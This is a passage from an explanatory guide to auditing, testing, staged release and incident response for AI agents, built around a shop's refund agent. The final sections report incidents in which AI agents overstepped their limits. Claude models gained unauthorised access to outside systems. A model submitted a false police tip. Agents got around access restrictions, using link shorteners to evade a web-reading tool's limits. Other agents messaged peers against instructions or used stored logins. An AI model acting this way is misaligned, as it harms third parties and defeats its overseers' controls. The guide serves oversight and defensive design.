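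The task identifier connects the refund to the lookup before it and the email after it. Chen and colleagues point out that such connections stay implicit when the harness records only isolated tool calls. The "information used" field records where the contents of each step came from.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

An audit trail should be append-only, meaning programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. The harness needs permission to add entries, and the agent needs no access. But whoever administers the storage may be able to change entries, so many designs also use a hash chain.

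Changing a single character of a text gives it a completely different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, calculates the hash of each entry like this:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

Each hash therefore depends on all the entries before it. Here is a chain for the refund ticket, with invented four-character codes in place of real ones, which are much longer:

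| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 5521 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refund $40 on order 5521 | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | Email customer 123 | b04a | 19d7 |

Suppose somebody later changes the amount in entry 2 to $4. Software that checks the chain recalculates the hash and gets 52f9 instead of b04a. If the person also replaces the stored hash with 52f9, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still lists b04a as the previous hash. The person then has to rewrite entry 3, which changes its hash from 19d7 to, say, 8a33.

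After that, the chain is consistent again. Only someone who kept a copy of the original last hash, 19d7, can detect the change. Deleting entry 3 would also leave a valid chain of two entries. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets the operator copy the latest hash to outside storage, such as a file store that blocks changes.

The copy has to be kept where the operator can't change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log can reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the company that runs it. The paper proposes putting the hashes on a blockchain and suggests trusted timestamping services as one alternative. Hua and colleagues' system also sends the user a signed hash after every record. The shop could email the latest hash to its outside accountant every night. Any later change to entries from that day or earlier would then be detectable.

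### What a hash chain can't reveal

A hash chain protects a false entry just as well as a true one. If a faulty refund tool records $40 but sends $400, every hash will still match.

The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another hash-chained log for agents, explicitly excludes this problem from its goals. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none, while a separate log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

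Zhao and colleagues also prove that this limit applies to any check that uses only the operator's own records. For example, a clerk might have approved every refund above $100 in May, or there might have been one more refund, of $4,000, that nobody approved and the harness never recorded. The shop's log, its hashes and the accountant's copies would be the same in both cases. A check that reads only these records must give the same answer for both, so it can never safely confirm that clerks approved every large refund.

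The shop needs a second record from something the agent and harness don't control. For refunds, this is the payment service's list, which the shop should compare with its own log every day. A refund that appears only in the payment service's list went unrecorded, while one that appears only in the log may never have happened or may still be processing. For emails, the shop can use the mail server's delivery log.

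Such a comparison is useful only if the shop states exactly what it claims. "A clerk approves large refunds" is too vague to check. Zhao and colleagues would have the shop name the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records used and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the shop could claim that "for every refund above $100 in May, a clerk approved that order and amount before payment, under policy version 7."

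One unapproved refund contradicts the claim if the approval log is complete. To support the claim, the shop has to match every large refund in the payment service's list with an approval. If the approval log for one afternoon is missing, the verdict for that afternoon's refunds is "undecidable", because an approval may have existed. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested the method on real records, but it follows ordinary auditing practice.

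### Tracing standards

Engineers already record how requests move through software, mainly to find faults and delays. The open-source project OpenTelemetry defines a common format for these records. A trace contains all the steps of one task under a shared identifier, and each step is a "span" with a start and end time.

OpenTelemetry is developing common names for the steps an agent takes, so that tools from different companies can read the same traces. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers model calls, agent steps, inputs and outputs, and measurements. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol.

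None of these conventions is final. The database company Greptime (2026) reported in May that they still had "Development" status and that the project had published no date for a stable version. A later page by TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, gives the same status. Some names have already changed, such as the field "gen_ai.system", which became "gen_ai.provider.name" in version 1.37. Existing programs keep using the old names by default, so two of the shop's programs could label the same fact differently. The shop can use the conventions now if it records which version each program follows.

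The shop needs an audit trail separate from its traces, although the two can share a task identifier. Engineers often keep only a sample of traces and delete them after a few weeks, which is fine for finding slow requests. The audit trail needs to include every refund and be kept for much longer.

Formal standards for logging by AI systems are further along. According to Zhao and colleagues, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by September 2026, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval.

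### Private data and secrets

A detailed audit trail collects customers' names, addresses and complaints in one place. Anyone who can read it may learn more than they could from the customer database, so the shop should restrict access and record who reads it. The second record, the payment service's list, can be much smaller because checking refunds requires only order numbers, amounts and times.

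The harness should never write credentials to the log. PocketOS's agent caused the deletion with a token it had found in an unrelated file, and an agent could find tokens in a log the same way. The record above therefore contains the token's number but not the token. The harness should also remove any passwords or card numbers from tool results before it saves the results.

Nobody may change anything in the chain, so *aiAuthZ* keeps personal data erasable by storing private details in encrypted form, separately from the facts the chain protects. The chain covers only a hash of those details. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted details, marks the entry and adds a new entry to record the erasure. Every hash still matches, and the shop can still show that a refund took place and which rule allowed it.

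The remaining hash can still reveal erased details, because anyone who suspects that an entry contained a particular email address can hash that address and compare the result. To prevent this, the shop can add a random value to the details before hashing them and erase that value when it erases the details.

Different fields in the record can have different retention periods. The shop needs the full record for as long as a customer or bank can dispute the refund, plus time to investigate. After that, it can erase the ticket's text and keep the amount, time and policy version. Tax law usually requires a business to keep payment records for several years.

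### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. A July 2026 amendment set the current start dates for this duty, which Zhao and colleagues give as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Act as passed in 2024 also requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

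An agent that refunds missing parcels probably isn't high-risk, so the Act may not require the shop to keep logs. An agent that screens job applicants probably is high-risk, but Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question or who should write them, so a company could comply and still be unable to explain a wrong decision.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, but it doesn't specify a number of days. The shop has to choose a retention period for each field and be able to justify it.

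### How many companies can audit their agents

In October 2026 the security company Illumio published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

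*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the survey covered 10 markets. Illumio has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other and concludes from the survey that companies should restrict what AI can reach. Its chief executive had already promoted "breach containment" when the company announced an earlier survey in 2025.

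The 49% also reflects only what respondents believe about their own companies. Nobody asked them to produce the record of a particular action, and the drop from 84% suggests that confidence falls as the question becomes more specific, so the true share could well be lower.

A smaller survey found that more than two thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, questioned 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity controls for software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Both surveys' results favour their sponsors' products, but the second result is what one would expect where agents use employees' logins.

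### Reconstructing one wrong refund

The shop can test its own audit trail by choosing a refund that a clerk later found to be wrong. It gives the records to somebody who didn't build the agent and can't question the engineers or the model. This person should be able to work out:

- who asked for the refund, and on whose behalf the agent acted
- what the agent had read before it decided
- which permission and rule allowed the payment, and whether anybody approved it
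- what the harness sent, and what the payment service did
- what the agent told the customer

Incomplete records can make an agent's harmful behavior hard to reproduce, as Wang and colleagues found when they worked from public reports. In 51 of their replications, their five main models did no harm at first. Eleven of these needed a product detail that the reports had left out, and 8 of the 11 reproduced the harm once the researchers restored it. In all, 12 of the 51 never reproduced the harm, mostly because the reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step. Public reports seldom include the model's version, its general instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful step. The shop has all of these when the agent acts and only has to save them. It can't rely on running the agent again later, because the model may act differently.

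Suppose the $40 refund turns out to be wrong because the "missing" item was on its way in a second parcel. The model's stated reason, "one item missing from the parcel", doesn't explain the mistake, so the stranger needs the saved result of the order lookup to tell which tool to fix. If the result listed a second parcel in transit, the agent overlooked it, and engineers can make the refund tool reject claims for items that haven't arrived yet. If it listed only one parcel, the agent had no way to know about the second, and engineers need to fix the lookup tool.

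## Testing before release and responding to failures afterwards

Suppose the engineers find that the order lookup listed only one of two parcels, which led the agent to refund an item that was still on its way. They correct the lookup and must then decide whether the agent can go back to handling all 600 tickets a day. The shop can release the agent in stages and set the condition for passing each stage before it begins. Trying the agent on a few tickets is not enough, because it could handle most tickets well and still fail on every ticket of one kind.

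### Five stages of release

The numbers below are examples, and a shop that pays larger refunds would want stricter ones.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated services | The agent serves invented customers, and the payment and email services are imitations | No wrong write on 300 varied tickets |
| Injected faults | Engineers make the simulated services fail on purpose | No duplicate refund or email, and no claim of success when the outcome is unknown |
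| Proposals only | The agent reads real tickets and proposes actions, while clerks handle the same tickets as usual | No proposal on 300 new tickets that would have done serious harm |
| A small share | The agent handles 5% of real tickets, or 30 a day, and a clerk checks every write the same day | Ten days without a serious error, and a successful practice of the emergency stop |
| Wider use | The share rises to 25%, then 50%, then all tickets | At each step, staff reverse no larger share of the agent's changes than of the clerks' own |

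Testing on simulated services is cheap and harmless, but the simulations contain only the quirks that engineers knew to build in. SaaStr didn't know that its test and live data shared a database, so a simulation it designed would probably have left that out. The third stage uses real tickets because they expose some of the quirks that engineers didn't know about.

Engineers often call the third stage shadow mode. The harness records each write the agent requests without sending it. The agent's credential should permit only reading, so that a bug in the harness can't turn a proposal into a payment. Clerks shouldn't see the agent's proposal before they decide, because they might copy it. When the agent and the clerk disagree, a manager has to decide which is right, since the clerk is sometimes wrong.

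Shadow mode is weaker at testing what the agent does after its first write. The agent needs a reply to its refund request before it can continue, so the harness has to make one up. The customer also sees and answers only the clerk's email, so the agent's email gets no real reply. Only live work can test those later steps, and the shop should start with few tickets and low limits. It should pick the tickets at random. If clerks hand over the easy ones, ten good days are little evidence that the agent can handle the rest.

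A new model, a reworded instruction or a changed refund policy can alter the agent's behaviour, so the agent should go back to the first stage after any such change. Much of the testing in that stage can run automatically overnight.

### How to inject a fault

Payment services rarely lose a reply, so the shop could wait months to see how its agent copes. A fault injector is a program that causes such failures on demand. In LIMBO, the simulated company from the retry experiments, Li placed the injector between the agent's tools and the services. A test runs like this:

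1. The engineer picks a call, such as the second charge in the task, and a fault, such as a timeout.
2. When that call arrives, the injector lets the service check it. If the service would have rejected the call anyway, the agent receives the real error, and the injector waits for the next matching call.
3. The service carries out all, part or none of the request, depending on the fault, and the agent receives the planned response.
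4. The agent decides what to do. A simulated clock lets it wait two hours without holding up the test.
5. When the agent has finished, the simulator completes any request still in transit. Only then does a program grade the result.

If grading began as soon as the agent said it was done, a refund that went out a minute later would not be counted.

The same fault occurs at the same point for every model, so the engineers can compare models fairly. These are some of the faults the shop could copy:

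| What the agent sees | What happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout | The service did nothing | Check, then send the request again |
| A timeout | The service carried out the request | Check, then move on |
| A timeout on a batch of ten changes | The service made the first five | Check, then send only the missing five |
| "Too many requests", with a waiting time | The service did nothing | Wait, then try again |
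| The same "unavailable" error every time | The service is down | Stop and report it |
| An error because a field has a new name | The service did nothing | Correct the field and try again |

Li made the timeout message identical whether or not the service had acted. An agent that always retries will duplicate the action if the service had already acted, and one that never retries will leave a customer unpaid if it had not. Each agent would look correct in the other case, so exposing both habits requires testing both cases.

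### Inspecting every effect

Suppose the agent has to charge a customer $40 for a replacement item. The request times out, the agent charges the card again, notices the duplicate and refunds $40. A test that checks only the final balance will pass, because the shop has received the correct $40. But as Li points out, "a refunded double charge was still charged." The customer was $80 out of pocket until the refund arrived and may have gone overdrawn.

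LIMBO's ledger of effects therefore supports two separate tests of each required action:

task success: effects still standing at the end ≥ effects required

exactly-once success: the same, and effects that ever happened ≤ effects required

Here the task required one charge. The agent made two and one still stands, so it completed the task but failed the exactly-once test. An agent that damages an unrelated record fails both the task and the test.

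Most fault-injection benchmarks don't track whether a failed write actually took effect. In a review of earlier work, Li finds this gap in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), which includes timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and renamed fields, in *AgentChaos* (Tan and colleagues, 2026), which corrupts the model responses that teams of agents rely on, and in similar benchmarks. They score task completion, so a duplicate refund doesn't lower an agent's score. A high score is evidence that an agent can finish its work despite errors, which a shop also needs, but the shop has to check for duplicate refunds itself.

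Li describes *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) as one of a group of works that argue for measuring reliability and cost as well as accuracy. Engineers have to run each kind of ticket several times and look at the results for each kind separately to learn whether an agent fails occasionally on any ticket or always on one kind, such as gift orders. Repeated runs also expose occasional failures, since an agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt will succeed eight times in a row only 43% of the time.

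### Replaying known incidents before a new version

A new model can make mistakes that the old one didn't, so Wang and colleagues propose that AI companies rerun all of ROGUE-AI, the collection of rebuilt incidents, before every release. A result counts as a regression if the new model clearly causes harm where earlier models caused none, and as an improvement if the reverse happens. One audit costs $0.54 to $47, depending on the model's price, and rebuilding an incident cost $3.28 on average, so even a small company can afford this.

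A clean replay can mislead if the test was too easy. To find such tests, Wang and colleagues ran a cheap model through the replications and told it to follow everything it read. This check flagged 44 of the 51 replications in which none of the five main models had done harm, but only 6 of the 55 in which the hazard had caused harm. In many of the 44, the task may have given the agent no reason to take the harmful step, so the clean result is weak evidence that the models were cautious. The shop can run a deliberately reckless agent through its own tests and look closely at any test this agent passes.

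Rebuilding an incident from public reports also involves guesswork. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, the overall rate of harm was almost the same, but the two versions had the same outcome, harm or no harm, for only 6 of the 11.

Models might also recognise a famous incident from their training data and behave better than usual. Three models, shown the opening of each replication, named the right incident in 12 of 108 cases. Harm occurred in 7 of those 12 and in 48 of the other 96, so recognition doesn't seem to have made the agents safer, though 12 cases is a small sample. Future models may recognise more of the incidents because the replications are now public. They are less likely to recognise the shop's own incidents.

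The shop could write two tests for the refund of the item in the second parcel. In one, the customer reports a missing item that is still in transit, and the agent should explain that it is on its way. In the other, the carrier has lost the item, and the agent should pay the refund. With only the first test, engineers could make the agent pass by having it refuse every claim.

### What a clean test proves

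Suppose the agent handles 300 test tickets without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tickets are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%.

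| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows on 600 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.6, or about four a week |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test can't rule out six failures a day. If each were a wrong $40 refund, the shop would lose $240 a day. With one failure in the 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Wang and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives 11% for 30 clean sessions.

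The calculation assumes that each run provides fresh evidence. Ten tickets repeated 30 times also make 300 runs, but an agent that gets a ticket right once will often get it right again. Wang and colleagues repeated 15 of their replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. Every replication that had caused harm in the main runs did so again, and every one that had caused none stayed clean. A common way to adjust for this is:

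effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of runs per ticket, and r measures how closely those runs agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. With 300 runs at 30 per ticket and r = 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 19 independent runs, and the bound is about 15% instead of 1%. If r is 1, the test is equivalent to only ten independent runs. A test with no failures gives no way to estimate r, so it is better to use 300 different tickets.

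If a language model writes all 300 tickets, they may vary in wording but never include, for example, an order sent in two parcels. The test then can't show how the agent handles such orders. Random tickets from the shop's own queue are better evidence, but they often miss rare traps. If one ticket in a thousand contains a certain trap, there is about a 74% chance that none of 300 random tickets will contain it. The shop therefore needs both a random sample, to estimate how often the agent fails, and tests written for the dangers it already knows about.

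The bound also no longer holds if engineers use the same tickets to repair the agent. If the agent fails on three tickets and they adjust its instructions until all 300 pass, they have shown only that it can handle those 300. To claim a 1% bound for future tickets, the agent must pass 300 new ones.

### Responding to a failure

Even a careful release will let some failures through. When a clerk discovers that the agent has been refunding items that are still in transit, the shop should act in this order:

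1. Stop the agent. The harness refuses every new tool call, from every copy of the agent. Any clerk should be able to do this without asking, but only a named manager should be able to restart the agent.
2. Revoke its credentials, in case the switch missed a copy.
3. Find every affected record, including those that nobody has complained about.
4. Repair the damage by restoring records or compensating, under a different credential.
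5. Tell the people affected what happened and what they need to do.
6. Add the case to the tests, then take the corrected agent through the stages again.

Revoking a credential may not work immediately. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. If tokens last ten minutes, the agent could keep paying refunds for up to ten minutes after revocation unless the payment service can block its account.

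Neither step recalls a request that has already gone out. Once the harness has sent it, the payment service holds its own copy and may already have checked the credential. In LIMBO, some requests took effect two hours after the agent sent them. Other software in the shop may also be holding work for later:

| What may still happen | How to stop it |
|---|---|
| The payment service pays a refund from its queue | Cancel the refund there, if the service allows it |
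| The shop's software releases refunds after their one-hour delay | Pause the release program |
| An outbox delivers emails the agent has written | Pause the outbox |
| A library resends a request that timed out | Shut down the program that is running the library |
| A clerk approves a request from before the stop | Cancel all pending approvals |

The shop should practise this in its test environment. An engineer can stop the agent during a batch of refunds, count the refunds immediately, and count them again two hours later. If the number has risen, something in the table was still running after the stop. The shop should also count twice after a real failure, because a count made straight after the stop may miss late payments.

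Companies should tell affected customers about a mistake before they finish counting how many people it affected, because someone whose parcel is on its way to the wrong house can do more about it today than next week. If the mistake exposed personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator.

### Searching for every affected case

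Finding all the records affected by a fault is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's search for such records went wrong. During cybersecurity tests, several Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

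Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. It found three incidents and reported them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out the roughly 2% that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring because a search that missed them would probably miss unknown ones too. It found no others as severe.

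The shop can search the same way. The known complaints may all concern large orders, but the fault lies in the lookup, so the search should cover every refund since engineers last changed that tool. A simple program can pick out orders sent in more than one parcel for clerks to review. The clerks should also check a random sample of the refunds the program left out. If it left out 10,000 and a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, up to about 100 of the 10,000 could still be wrong under the 3/n bound.

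### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A test can do harm if the agent can reach real services. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was following instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about homicides. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

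The police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic contacted them, 81 days after it was submitted. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the date of contact as 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The spam label therefore kept investigators from wasting time on the tip, without any involvement from Anthropic.

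Two days later, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents. The report classifies most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping."

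Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic switched off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, access will stay off until the company is confident that it can control its agents. Сизов adds that Anthropic found the problems in a review that began in July. The published dates don't show how much of the 81 days passed before anyone noticed the tip and how much passed between then and telling the police. Cutting access prevents further false tips, but Anthropic will have to test web browsing on simulated sites, which lack many of the quirks of real ones.

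Instructions alone are a poor substitute for cutting access. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the start of the Hugging Face break-in with 70 agents, half of which couldn't finish their task because the decryption key they needed had been given to another agent. Of those 35 agents, 11 asked for their key on a shared message board listed in a configuration file, but none of the 70 posted anything when the file listed a read-only service instead. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key messaged other agents even though their instructions forbade it. That run also included a sentence about scoring that wasn't in the original reports, which may have added pressure. Saved logins pose a similar risk. In a replication of an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian health portal, agents used a login stored in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

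To catch the false tip on the day, Anthropic would have needed to monitor what its agents changed outside the company:

- A statement of what each task may change. A test on random web pages has no need to change any of them, so a program could treat every submitted form as a violation without having to judge its contents.
- A record made outside the agent. Web traffic is usually encrypted, so the software that relays the agent's requests has to see them before encryption, and it has to log which ones submit data.
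- A check on where each request finally arrives. A shortened link hides its destination, and a web address can itself carry data out.
- The power to hold a submission. An alert an hour later would have shortened the delay, but the tip would already have been on the police website.
- A named person who reads the alerts each day and can contact the owner of an affected site.

Anthropic has built part of this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The Philadelphia task involved real web pages by design, so a detector for unexpected access might not have reacted. The shop's test environment is easier to monitor because nothing in it should reach a real customer. Its network can block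 all outside connections and log each attempt for an engineer to investigate the same day.
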